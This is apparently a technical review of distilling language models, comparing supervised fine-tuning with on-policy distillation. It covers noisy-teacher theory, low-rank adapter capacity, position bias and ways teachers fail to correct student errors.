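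The theory is still far from practical use in language models. When the total reward is at most 1, OVI's guarantee for $H$ steps and a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ needs on the order of $H^5/\varepsilon^4$ teacher queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 steps and a loss of at most 10 percentage points, that is on the order of $10^{14}$ queries. The experiments used simulated control tasks, with a teacher network 64 units wide and students no wider than that.

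Values can also be harder to represent than actions. A student can memorise the opening 8 × 3 without learning which other openings work, but to value a partial solution correctly it has to predict whether the teacher could finish it. That may be harder for a small model than copying the teacher's usual method.

### When the teacher makes mistakes

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* studies a student that has enough capacity but learns from an unreliable teacher. At each step, the noisy teacher follows an ideal teacher $\pi^\star$ with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution $\nu$:

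$$\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^\star + \eta\,\nu.$$

The aim is to match the ideal teacher, but SFT can still meet its guarantee by copying the noisy teacher, including its mistakes.

One construction in the proof is a sequence of steps with one right action at each, where any wrong action leads to an inescapable state. Two candidate policies differ only at the last step, and a student trained on the noisy teacher's traces has to learn from them which policy is the ideal teacher's. With 31 steps and an error rate of 20%, the noisy teacher reaches the last step in $0.8^{30}$ of its attempts, or about 1 in 800. The other traces contain no information about that step. A student that generates its own rollouts can reach the last step every time and query the teacher there.

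The general theorem multiplies the offline error bound by $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, apart from constants, when the ideal teacher is deterministic. For the same numbers,

$$(1-0.2)^{-(31+2)} = 0.8^{-33} \approx 1{,}578,$$

so the guarantee needs about 1,600 times as many traces as it would with a perfect teacher. A matching lower bound has the exponent $H+1$, so no offline method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

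| Error rate per step | Steps | Traces without an error | Factor $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 2.8 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,600 |
| 20% | 31 | 0.1% | 1,578 |

For small error rates, the factor is close to one divided by the share of traces that contain no error. If half of the teacher's traces contain no error, the data requirement only about doubles. The factor becomes very large when almost every trace contains an error. But the worst case requires everything after an error in a trace to be useless. Reasoning models often correct their mistakes, and those traces can still be informative.

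### How much interaction helps with a noisy teacher

When the developer knows the error rate and the noise distribution, an interactive algorithm called NAIL needs a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed squared distance from the ideal teacher. For 31 steps and an error rate of 20%, $H^2/(1-\eta)^2$ is about 1,500, almost the same as the offline factor. The offline requirement also grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so NAIL's guarantee is no better at this length. At 100 steps, its factor is about 15,600, while the offline factor is 7.7 billion.

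A stronger result applies when the ideal teacher is deterministic. The interactive algorithm then works without information about the noise, and its data requirement doesn't depend on the horizon. Noise increases the requirement by a factor of $1/(1-\eta(1+\rho))^2$, again apart from constants, where $\eta$ is the error rate and $\rho$ is the largest probability that the noise gives to any one action. With an error rate of 20% and noise spread evenly over seven digits, the factor is about 1.7.

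The guarantee requires $\eta(1+\rho)$ to be less than 1. This ensures that the right action is the noisy teacher's most probable action in every state, so the student can identify it from enough answers. If a teacher consistently makes a mistake in some state, asking it again only confirms the mistake. Language models make both random and consistent errors, and this theory helps only with the random ones.

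### Experiments with noisy teachers

The researchers tested the noise theory by training small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing the running sum after each number. Until its first wrong digit, the noisy teacher had a 20% chance of replacing each sum with a random digit. After that, every digit it wrote was random.

| Training | Perfect teacher | Noisy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Learned fastest | Failed |
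| On-policy distillation, forward KL | Stayed near chance | Failed |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | Learned | Failed |
| Greedy rollouts, forward KL | Learned | Perfect accuracy |
| Greedy rollouts, reverse KL | Learned | Perfect accuracy |

In the last two rows, which the researchers call practical versions of NAIL, the student always writes its most probable token when it generates training attempts. Ordinary on-policy distillation samples tokens at random instead. It failed with the noisy teacher, as SFT did, so training on the student's own states was not enough.

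A random digit is sometimes the right one, so the noisy teacher writes a wrong digit 17% of the time, and only about 0.3% of its traces contain no error. A student that matches these probabilities and samples from them will make errors just as often, so almost all of its rollouts will go wrong too. But the right digit is still by far the most probable, so greedy rollouts avoid these errors. Sampling with a little randomness still worked with the noisy teacher, but more randomness hurt.

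The design of the task makes early mistakes unusually harmful, because once the student has written a wrong digit, even an otherwise perfect teacher gives it random labels. DAgger ordinarily relies on a teacher that can show the student how to recover. On-policy distillation with forward KL failed even with the perfect teacher because an untrained student soon writes a wrong digit, which makes all its later labels useless.

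The researchers also varied the length of the sums and the error rate. SFT did well on shorter sums and with less noise. In some intermediate cases, a little noise helped it, perhaps because the traces then covered more varied states. The versions with greedy rollouts were stable in almost every setting.

A second test used GSM8K word problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as the student. The student began at 9% accuracy. In the "clean" condition, the teacher was sampled at temperature 1 and had 60% accuracy. The noisy condition used temperature 4, which makes improbable tokens much more likely. At that setting, the teacher solved no problems and often wrote random characters.

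With the clean teacher, every on-policy method beat SFT by a wide margin, and those using forward KL reached about 40%. With the noisy teacher, SFT and ordinary on-policy distillation failed. The main text of *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* reports that only greedy rollouts with reverse KL remained effective. However, its appendix reports that greedy rollouts worked with either KL and raised the student above its starting accuracy.

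A developer could easily remove this extreme form of noise. Raising the temperature changes a model's token probabilities but not their order, so the most probable token is the same at temperature 4 as at temperature 1, and greedy traces from the noisy teacher would have been as good as those from the clean one. The experiment shows that a student can learn something useful from very noisy feedback on its greedy rollouts, but it did not compare this with SFT on greedy traces. The student was also much smaller than its teacher, so limited capacity may explain the results with the clean teacher.

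### Do rollouts help when student and teacher share an architecture?

According to the introduction of *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, on-policy distillation beats SFT even when a teacher trained by reinforcement learning has the same architecture as its student. Limited capacity could not explain such a gap, so the paper proposes noise as an explanation. But Zhang and colleagues tested this case directly and found no gain from on-policy distillation, and Bao and colleagues found differences of at most one point.

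The direct tests are stronger evidence than the claim in the introduction, which relies on earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues and by Thinking Machines. The Thinking Machines experiment used different teachers for SFT and on-policy distillation. The noise paper's own test with matching architectures and a perfect teacher was the addition task, where SFT learned fastest, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues.

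Noise could still matter for other teachers of the same architecture, because the trained copies may have made too few random errors to show its effect. For the Countdown puzzles, Zhang and colleagues sampled the SFT traces from the teacher's full distribution, so the traces could contain rare bad tokens. At test time, they sampled only from the most probable tokens, which would remove many of the errors a student had copied. On-policy distillation might not have revealed a problem with noise in any case, because its ordinary form also failed with the noisy teacher in the addition task.

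### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment would have to vary noise, capacity and horizon one at a time to separate their effects. Running sums are a good task for this because longer problems repeat the same kind of step. Researchers could vary the length from one step to several thousand, the teacher's error rate from zero up, and the student's size from the teacher's size down.

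For every combination, they would train one student on states that the teacher wrote and another on states that the student wrote. Both would need the same loss, the same kind of labels and the same number of labelled tokens. The teacher would have to behave very differently from the untrained student and give useful labels after the student's mistakes. The explanations predict different patterns:

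| Explanation | Conditions in which rollouts should help | Effect of longer solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding errors alone | Perfect teacher, student of the same size | The advantage grows with length |
| Limited capacity | Perfect teacher, smaller student | An advantage can appear even with one step |
| Noisy teacher | Teacher with random errors, student of the same size | The advantage is small until $\eta H$ is about 1, then grows quickly |

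The noisy conditions should also include students trained by SFT on the teacher's greedy traces. If those students did as well as the ones trained on rollouts, cleaner traces would be enough to solve the problem. Both greedy and sampled rollouts should be tested under noise too, since too much randomness in the rollouts made training fail in the addition task.

No published experiment covers all these combinations. The addition experiments varied noise and length but kept the student's size fixed. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of traces from different sources did not isolate capacity. A cleaner way to vary capacity in a language model would be to use the same teacher and starting model throughout and change only how many of the student's weights are trainable.

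## What changes when only an adapter is trained?

Training an adapter instead of the whole model reduces a student's capacity but keeps the starting model, the teacher and the problems the same. The most common adapter, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), sets an exact limit on how training can change each layer.

### What a low-rank adapter can change

For a frozen weight matrix $W$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, LoRA's two trainable matrices have these shapes:

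$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}}\times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times d_{\text{in}}}.$$

The developer chooses the rank $r$, often between 1 and 256, and a fixed scale $\alpha$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. The adapter has $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ trainable numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $W$ and rank 32, that is 262,144, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in $W$.

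Apart from the scale, the adapter adds this to the layer's output for an input $x$:

$$BAx = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i \cdot x),$$

where $a_i$ is a row of $A$ and $b_i$ a column of $B$. Each term measures one feature of the input and adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the output, so a rank-32 adapter can change the layer's response to at most 32 independent features. If full training changed the response to 1,000 such features by equal amounts, the best rank-32 copy of the change would capture 3.2% of its squared size.

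Training only an adapter on a frozen model limits which students are possible. A student whose weights are all trained can always match a teacher that began as a copy of it, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but a student with only an adapter may not be able to. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified single-layer model that the adapter's rank limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Still, different weight changes can produce similar behaviour, so a low-rank change may be enough to match the teacher even if the teacher's change was not low-rank.

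The theory of misspecified students suggests that training on rollouts helps more when the student cannot match its teacher. If this holds for adapters, rollouts should have a larger advantage over fixed traces in adapter training than in full training, and the advantage should shrink as the adapter's rank rises. This is an inference, because none of the theorems is about adapters.

### The gap to full training after each method

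Thinking Machines trained both the full model and a rank-32 adapter in their mathematics experiment. Full training scored 60% on AIME'24 after SFT and 70% after on-policy distillation. The adapter trailed it by 13% after SFT but by only 6% after distillation. If those gaps are percentage points, the adapter rose from about 47% to 64%. If they are relative, it rose from about 52% to 66%. Either way, the adapter gained more than full training, as the inference predicts.

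The comparison does not include an adapter that was trained further on fixed traces instead of rollouts. The adapter might have caught up after any second stage of training, especially if both students were approaching the limit of what they could learn from their teacher. The result also comes from only one adapter rank and one small exam.

*SRPO* (2026), which combines written self-reflection with on-policy distillation, reports a smaller gap, with a rank-128 adapter reaching 97.8% of full training's accuracy on AIME'24. The paper contrasts this with the 13% gap that Thinking Machines found after SFT, and suggests that feedback on every token suits low-rank updates. But SFT also gives a target for every token, and the two figures come from different ranks and training pipelines.

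A small experiment in *PreFT* (2026) provides limited evidence against the inference. The student's adapter is active only while the model processes the prompt, whereas the teacher's is also active during generation, so the student is more restricted than its teacher. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, on-policy distillation improved GSM8K accuracy very slightly and made the model worse at following instructions. The evidence is limited because the teacher was itself only a rank-1 adapter on a weak model.

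### On-policy updates use fewer directions

Two groups examined fully trained models to see how much of each weight change a low-rank update could hold. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) paused training about 20% of the way through, found the 16 main directions of the weight change so far, and confined the rest of training to them. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on-policy distillation did as well as it had without the restriction, while SFT did worse. This restriction is tighter than that of a rank-16 adapter, which can keep adjusting its directions.

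But the two runs also differed in other ways. SFT started from the base model and used ten times the learning rate, while on-policy distillation started from a model that had already finished SFT and had less left to learn. When Shen and colleagues ran the distillation on text that the current student had not generated, the update was just as concentrated in a few directions. Adding a reward for correct answers did change the pattern. So the concentration seems to depend more on the training objective than on the source of the text.

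Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model and the same teacher. They kept only the largest 1% of directions in each weight change, scaled them up to the size of the whole change and added them to the starting model.

| AIME'24 accuracy | Starting model | Full change | Largest 1% of directions, rescaled |
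|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 29.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| SFT | 29.2% | 38.3% | 1.7% |

Very few directions are enough to capture the on-policy gain. The collapse after SFT is harder to interpret. Before rescaling, the SFT change was 17 times larger than the on-policy change and less concentrated, so rescaling stretched its main directions further. Stretching a few directions too far can make a model fail even if an adapter trained under the same limit would have worked.

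### Low loss with poor behaviour

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, tested adapters on conversations that must follow a procedure, such as booking a trip. They drew each procedure as a flowchart, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write conversations that followed it, and trained Qwen models on these conversations by SFT. The trained models served simulated customers, and a judge model rated task success from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for travel booking with a 3-billion-parameter model.

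| | Rank-32 adapter | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on held-out conversations | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Loss on the last four turns, epoch 3 to epoch 6 | 0.92 to 0.97 | 1.02 to 1.00 |
| Task success, judged by Claude | 2.54 | 4.11 |
| Task success, judged by GPT-4.1 | 3.64 | 4.32 |

The adapter predicted the written conversations better but handled its own conversations worse. It nearly always finished them, but it skipped decisions or left out required information. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, because the loss covers only states that the teacher wrote. But a few wrong words at a decision point can also ruin a booking while barely changing the average loss over all words. Dennis and colleagues did not measure the loss on the student's own conversations or train on them, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

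Dennis and colleagues read the rising loss on late turns as a sign that the adapter overfits and cannot keep track of the conversation. Yet the adapter's loss on those turns stayed below full training's even after the rise. The adapters trained for 20 epochs, although their held-out loss was lowest at epoch 3. The paper describes choosing the best checkpoint for full training but doesn't mention doing so for the adapters. If the tested adapters came from the end of training, overfitting from the extra epochs could explain part of the gap, and perhaps the even lower scores at ranks 64 and 128.

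Dennis and colleagues argue that the limit is structural, since the best rank-128 approximation captures only 43% to 51% of the squared size of full training's weight changes. But that figure measures how closely an adapter can copy those particular changes, and a different low-rank solution might follow the procedure equally well. Full training still did better in all three procedures they tested, under both judges, though the gaps were only a quarter to a half as large under GPT-4.1 as under Claude.

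### Capacity, information or training settings?

An adapter may fall behind in SFT because the dataset is too large for it. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines tried ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate for each. Adapters matched full training on small and medium-sized datasets. On larger ones, they learned at the normal pace at first, then slowed, and lower ranks slowed sooner. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 matched full training. One of these runs used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, that gives 320,000 bits of information, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters.

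That calculation does not apply to on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores every token. In the run described above, the student generated about 300,000 rollouts, not far short of the 400,000 solutions used for SFT. On-policy distillation might still give the student less new information, because after SFT the student already matches its teacher on most tokens.

A Stanford course project by Gernitis, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, tested whether denser feedback requires a higher rank. A 1.7-billion-parameter student learned mathematics either from right-or-wrong rewards or from on-policy distillation. It scored 37.5% before training. After distillation, it scored 42.7% with a rank-1 adapter and 42.0% with full training, and scores showed no trend across ranks up to 256. But each run used only 1,600 attempts, which left little for the adapter to store, and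 the project included no SFT runs for comparison.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) compressed the adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model to 13 trainable numbers and found a large difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy from 76% to 91%, and SFT raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and SFT reached 84%. They argue that SFT has to store every detail of a demonstration, relevant or not, whereas a reward singles out what makes an answer right. On-policy distillation has no such reward and also teaches the teacher's style, so it may not share the advantage. Some of the gain may also come from answer format, since the untrained model scores 88% on GSM8K in another evaluation in the paper.

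Training settings can also create a gap. Thinking Machines found that adapters need about ten times the learning rate of full training, and that large batches hurt adapters more than full training at any rank. They attribute the adapter's lag in the distillation experiment partly to the large batches used for SFT. If so, some of the 13% comes from an optimisation problem that a higher rank would not fix. The gap is usually much smaller in careful tests. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a comparison with 10 to 20 runs per method in which adapters lost 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

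Raising an adapter's rank can make training collapse. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that high-rank adapters collapsed during reinforcement learning from an untuned base model, which had not happened in *LoRA Without Regret*. *Structure Over Scale* attributes the difference to the combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training. An experiment that varies the rank but keeps the other training settings fixed may therefore measure stability instead of capacity.

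### One adapter trained both ways

Few studies compare training the same adapter on fixed solutions and on its own rollouts for the same problems, and the closest ones also change another variable. Zhao and colleagues used LoRA for both SFT and on-policy self-distillation, with the same dataset and number of samples. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

| Qwen3 student | Before training | After SFT | After 100 steps of self-distillation |
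|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| 4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 63.4% |

Self-distillation did better than SFT at every size, but for the two larger students most or nearly all of the difference came from SFT making the model worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this decline to the fixed solutions, which were concise and taught the models to reason more briefly. The on-policy teacher also worked in Qwen3's thinking mode, which produces long reasoning, while the student wrote its training attempts with that mode off.

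Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the method in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* and found that showing the teacher the reference solution barely changed its predictions. Passing on the habits of thinking mode had a much larger effect. The two adapters therefore learned from teachers with different styles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the states. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) matches the adapter settings more explicitly, using rank 64 for both methods, but it also compares written solutions with a teacher's full distribution.

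Training on a fixed dataset also differs from training on rollouts because the model often sees the same text many times. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on a 9-billion-parameter model's own correct solutions. One adapter saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and another saw the same problems as often but usually with a new solution. Both solved about 95% of held-out problems. After unrelated instruction tuning, the first fell to 86.0% while the second stayed at 95.0%. In a harsher test, raising the rank to 128 did not prevent the damage. The original model had written all the solutions in advance, so the benefit came from fresh text and did not require rollouts from the current student. If a study compares rollouts with repeated fixed solutions, rollouts could therefore show an advantage that new fixed solutions would also give.

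### Modules that feed a model its own hidden states

Some small added modules change what the model reads instead of how its layers work. A language model normally turns its last hidden state, a list of numbers, into a token and then reads that token as its next input. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, let the model skip the token for parts of its reasoning. A module called HybridLink, with about 10 million parameters for a 4-billion-parameter model, converts the hidden state $h_t$ directly into the next input:

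$$e_{t+1} = h_t + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_t),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are trainable matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function.

Zou and colleagues first freeze the model and train the module to reproduce the input vector of the correct next token. During this training, the model receives the correct earlier inputs at every position, a practice called teacher forcing. When the model is used, it receives the module's own outputs, which are never exactly right and need not match any token. SFT on gold traces has the same mismatch, except that here the errors are continuous. If each step adds an error of 1% and multiplies the existing error by 1.1, the error reaches 57% after 20 steps. With a multiplier of 0.9, it never exceeds 10%.

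To reduce the mismatch, Zou and colleagues run the model twice on each training example. The first pass uses the correct inputs and records the module's outputs. The second replaces the correct inputs with those outputs and trains the model and the module together. Because each output was produced with correct earlier inputs, this exposes the model to single-step errors but not to errors that build up over many steps. The targets stay fixed whatever the module produces, as in scheduled sampling.

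A final stage of reinforcement learning uses complete rollouts, in which the module takes its own outputs as input. The finished agents performed 10.4% better on average than the systems Zou and colleagues compared them with, but that figure reflects the combined effect of the new architecture, the training data and both kinds of training, so it does not show how much the second pass contributed.

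## When does training on a model's own rollouts fail?

After a student model makes a wrong turn, the teacher often assigns high probability to a continuation that follows from the mistake, so its scores may do little to discourage that continuation. In the ice-cube example from Thinking Machines, the teacher penalised only the phrases that led the student into pure arithmetic, and not the wrong final answer, even though the teacher solves the problem correctly itself.

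The early penalties can teach the student to avoid that line of reasoning, but not how to recover after starting down it, unless the teacher's predictions at some later token favor stopping and pointing out the problem.

In some cases the teacher does not penalise the student's mistake. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* gives an example in which a student falls into a repetition loop and the teacher also gives the repeated tokens high probability. Reverse KL can therefore be low while the student is looping. Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability, but that behaviour can include repetition.

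If feedback after a mistake mainly reinforces the mistake, training on problems the student usually fails should make it worse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. From 8,000 mathematics problems, they selected 1,034 that the student solved at most 75% of the time and used 904 for training. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the student's KL divergence from its teacher kept falling.

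The size of the harm is uncertain, because three runs of one configuration changed accuracy on the 30 AIME'24 problems by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7%. The same software raised a weaker student's GSM8K accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2%, but that test used a different student, teacher and set of problems. Yang and colleagues did not train the original student on problems it usually solves, so they can't show that the failed attempts caused the decline. Kim and colleagues' student, described earlier, did learn to recover from wrong starts when its reward depended on the final answer.

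### Early tokens teach more than late ones

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines which part of an attempt provides the useful feedback. A 0.6-billion-parameter student learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher in three runs. One run scored all the tokens in each attempt, one scored only the first 30%, and one scored only the last 30%. Scoring the first 30% worked about as well as scoring all the tokens, but the student learned almost nothing from the last 30%.

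One explanation is that the teacher also does poorly when it continues a long student attempt. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, took student attempts of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them at several lengths and had the teacher continue. The teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Where the teacher can't rescue an attempt, it can teach the student little. But the student was probably already stuck in attempts this long, so ordinary attempts may stay recoverable for longer.

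Another explanation is that most mistakes happen early. Zhu and colleagues found that more than 85% of the shifts to invalid reasoning occurred in the first 30% of an attempt. If that holds for these students too, the first 30% would contain most of the useful corrections even if the teacher were reliable throughout. The three-run experiment fits both explanations.

Longer rollouts can also make training unstable. Li and colleagues tried length limits from 500 to 15,000 tokens and got the best results at 3,000 and 7,000. At 10,000 and 15,000, training deteriorated in its later stages. At the 15,000-token limit, the student first became very uncertain at the ends of its responses, and the uncertainty then spread towards the beginning. This is a problem for the usual argument for training on rollouts, which is that they should help most on long solutions.

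*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* proposes giving more weight to tokens that come before most of the disagreement. With $A_t$ as the teacher's score for token $t$ and $T$ as the last token, the weight is

$$w_t = 1 + 0.5\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|A_k|}\right).$$

The three scored tokens in the ticket problem were "×" (+0.41), "74" (−5.70) and "54" (+0.05). If they made up the whole attempt, their weights would be 1.5, 1.47 and 1, so the faulty multiplication would keep nearly all the extra weight and the text that follows from it would get none.

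Across seven pairs of teacher and student, the method raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. The paper's headline gain of 6.9 points on AIME 2025 was measured after ten training steps, and it had shrunk to 1.7 points by the end of training. In a further test, the method gained 5.6 points, while weights that fell steadily with position gained only 0.7. That would mean the weights need to depend on the disagreements in each attempt. However, the baseline in this test was 43.3% on AIME 2025, while the same student scored only 17% to 18% in the main results, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

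### A teacher that looks a few tokens ahead

In the exact gradient for whole responses, each token's update depends on all later scores, which adds noise. According to *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, the worst-case variance of this gradient grows with the fourth power of the response length, compared with the square for next-token scoring. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the worst-case variance by 16 instead of 4.

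Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, have the teacher write a short continuation of the student's text instead. They had noticed that a teacher becomes more certain as it continues a student's text in its own words, but not as it reads more of the student's text.

1. The student writes an attempt, and the program finds the positions where the two models disagree most about the student's token.
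2. From each of these positions, the teacher writes up to 16 tokens.
3. The program keeps the first few tokens of each continuation. It chooses how many by weighing the teacher's uncertainty against the distance between the two models.
4. The student trains on these tokens by ordinary SFT, in addition to the usual scores on its own attempt.

With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the method raised the mathematics average from 33.7% to 38.0% and the programming average from 57.7% to 61.2%. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, the gains were 2.6 points in mathematics and 1.1 in programming. A mathematics problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. SFT alone reached 36.3% in mathematics with the smaller pair, so more than half of the method's gain there could come from putting teacher-written text back into the training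 data.

Among fixed continuation lengths, 8 tokens worked best in programming, and 12 and 16 did worse. Zhou and colleagues explain that a longer continuation takes the student further from the states it would reach alone. Choosing the length separately for each continuation gained only 0.35 points over a fixed length of 8.

A few tokens of the teacher's continuation are enough to show the student how to continue a sentence, but rarely enough to reveal a dead end in the reasoning. After the error "6 × 14 = 74", for example, the teacher may become increasingly confident as it writes "so 74 − 20 = 54". The method never checks whether a continuation leads to the right answer.

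### A teacher that knows the solution but does not look for the error

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher has the reference solution in its prompt. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this lets the teacher detect where the student went wrong, using incorrect attempts at logic puzzles and competition mathematics. One model marked the faulty sentences, and two others had to confirm each one.

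The researchers then measured how much the added solution changed the teacher's predictions just after the first faulty sentence, compared with sound sentences in the same attempt. They also measured whether it lowered the probability of the student's text there. The table gives the ranges, in standard deviations, across three problem sets for Qwen3-1.7B scoring its own attempts. A useful teacher would have a positive number in the first results column and a negative one in the second.

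| Added to the teacher's prompt | Extra change at the error | Change in log-probability of the student's text |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 to +0.14 | −0.14 to +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 to +0.99 | −0.90 to −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 to +0.25 | −0.14 to −0.07 |

With only the reference solution, the teacher hardly reacted to the errors. Its average score over a whole attempt didn't reliably separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem. A larger teacher did no better. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that the model has to search for an error by comparing the attempt with the solution step by step, and that a scoring pass doesn't allow this.

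Their remedy is to have a model first write a critique that quotes each faulty sentence and explains what is wrong with it. The teacher then scores the attempt with the critique in its prompt. To leave a practical dead end, a student needs to learn to use words such as "Wait" or "But" after an error. On the logic puzzles, such a word was the teacher's most probable token after an error 23.9% of the time with the critique, compared with 4.9% with only the reference solution.

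GPT-5.2 was also one of the judges that confirmed the errors, so this test may overstate the quality of its critiques. The student's own critiques were much weaker, quoting text within five sentences of a confirmed error in only about a fifth of the attempts. Still, in a training run on 320 puzzles, using critiques led to better accuracy on unfamiliar problems than reinforcement learning alone or a teacher given only the reference solution. The student's own critiques produced most of the gain that GPT-5.2's did and added 6% to the time per step. All the critics saw the reference solution, so the method requires one.

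### Students that fail too soon

A weak student may go wrong so early that nearly all the teacher's feedback is on attempts that can no longer succeed. In the running-sum task described earlier, an untrained student soon wrote a wrong digit, which made the rest of its labels useless. Reverse KL makes this worse because it can do little to reinforce a good step that the student almost never takes.

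The usual remedy is to begin with SFT. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on 200,000 mathematics solutions written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then applied on-policy distillation with about 30,000 other prompts. This student performed better throughout, and trained more stably, than one that began on-policy distillation directly from the base model. But it also learned from 200,000 additional solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from SFT itself and how much from more useful feedback afterwards.

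A developer can instead let the teacher write part of each attempt. In DAgger-style training of software agents, the teacher takes some of the turns, which helped most in the early stages. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher writes the beginning of a solution and the student continues it. The student imitates the beginning and is scored on its own part. This gives the student sensible states to work from, but it removes the student's own early mistakes from those attempts, which are the mistakes it most needs to correct.

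### Stronger teachers that teach less

A more accurate teacher can be worse for a given student. Li and colleagues used two teachers separately to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The student closed more than 80% of the gap in accuracy when the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a copy of the student that had been improved through reinforcement learning. It did not improve at all when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family, even though that model was slightly more accurate than JustRL-1.5B.

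They then made JustRL-1.5B the student and the 7-billion-parameter model its teacher. The student lost all its gains from reinforcement learning, even though the teacher scored higher than it did. Training on rollouts had moved the student towards the teacher's reasoning patterns, which were close to those it had before reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher needs to reason similarly to the student and offer something the student has not already learned. They measure similarity by the overlap between each model's 16 most likely tokens. In the successful run the overlap rose from about 72% to 91%, while in the failed run it stagnated. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) proposes using the overlap at the start of training to judge whether a student needs fresh rollouts or can learn from stored ones.

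The student's size also matters. In the experiments on position bias, students of 4 and 1.7 billion parameters reached better final averages with a 30-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. The 0.6-billion-parameter student did worse with the larger teacher, with a final average of 18.8% compared with 20.0% with the smaller one. After ten steps with the larger teacher, its score on the programming test MBPP+ had fallen from 28.4% to 23.1%.

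Researchers disagree about the cause. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* also found that the most accurate of four teachers was the least effective, and attributes this to token scores that don't distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. But Li and colleagues found that their failed teacher made this distinction about as well as their successful one. When they compared a right attempt with a wrong one, the failed teacher's average score was higher for the right attempt 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. They suspect instead that the failed teacher's corrections at different tokens cancelled out, but they did not test this.

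Some mismatches are technical. Two models may split the same characters into different tokens, for example in the tag that opens a section of reasoning. The teacher then gives the student's first token a very low probability, even though the text is the same. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, ignoring the affected tokens raised a student's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4% to 40.7%. Comparing the two models on the teacher's most probable tokens, instead of only the sampled one, gave 41.7% without this correction and 41.5% with it. Most of the apparent gain from comparing more tokens therefore came from avoiding the tokenization mismatch.

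Xing and colleagues address extreme disagreements about content. Their program accepts the ordinary score for a token with probability

$$\min\left\{1, \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}\right\},$$

and otherwise applies forward KL over the teacher's most probable tokens. In the ticket problem, the student gives "74" a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.001. The program accepts the ordinary score about once in 300 times. In the other cases, it pushes the student directly towards "84", which the score for "74" alone can't do.

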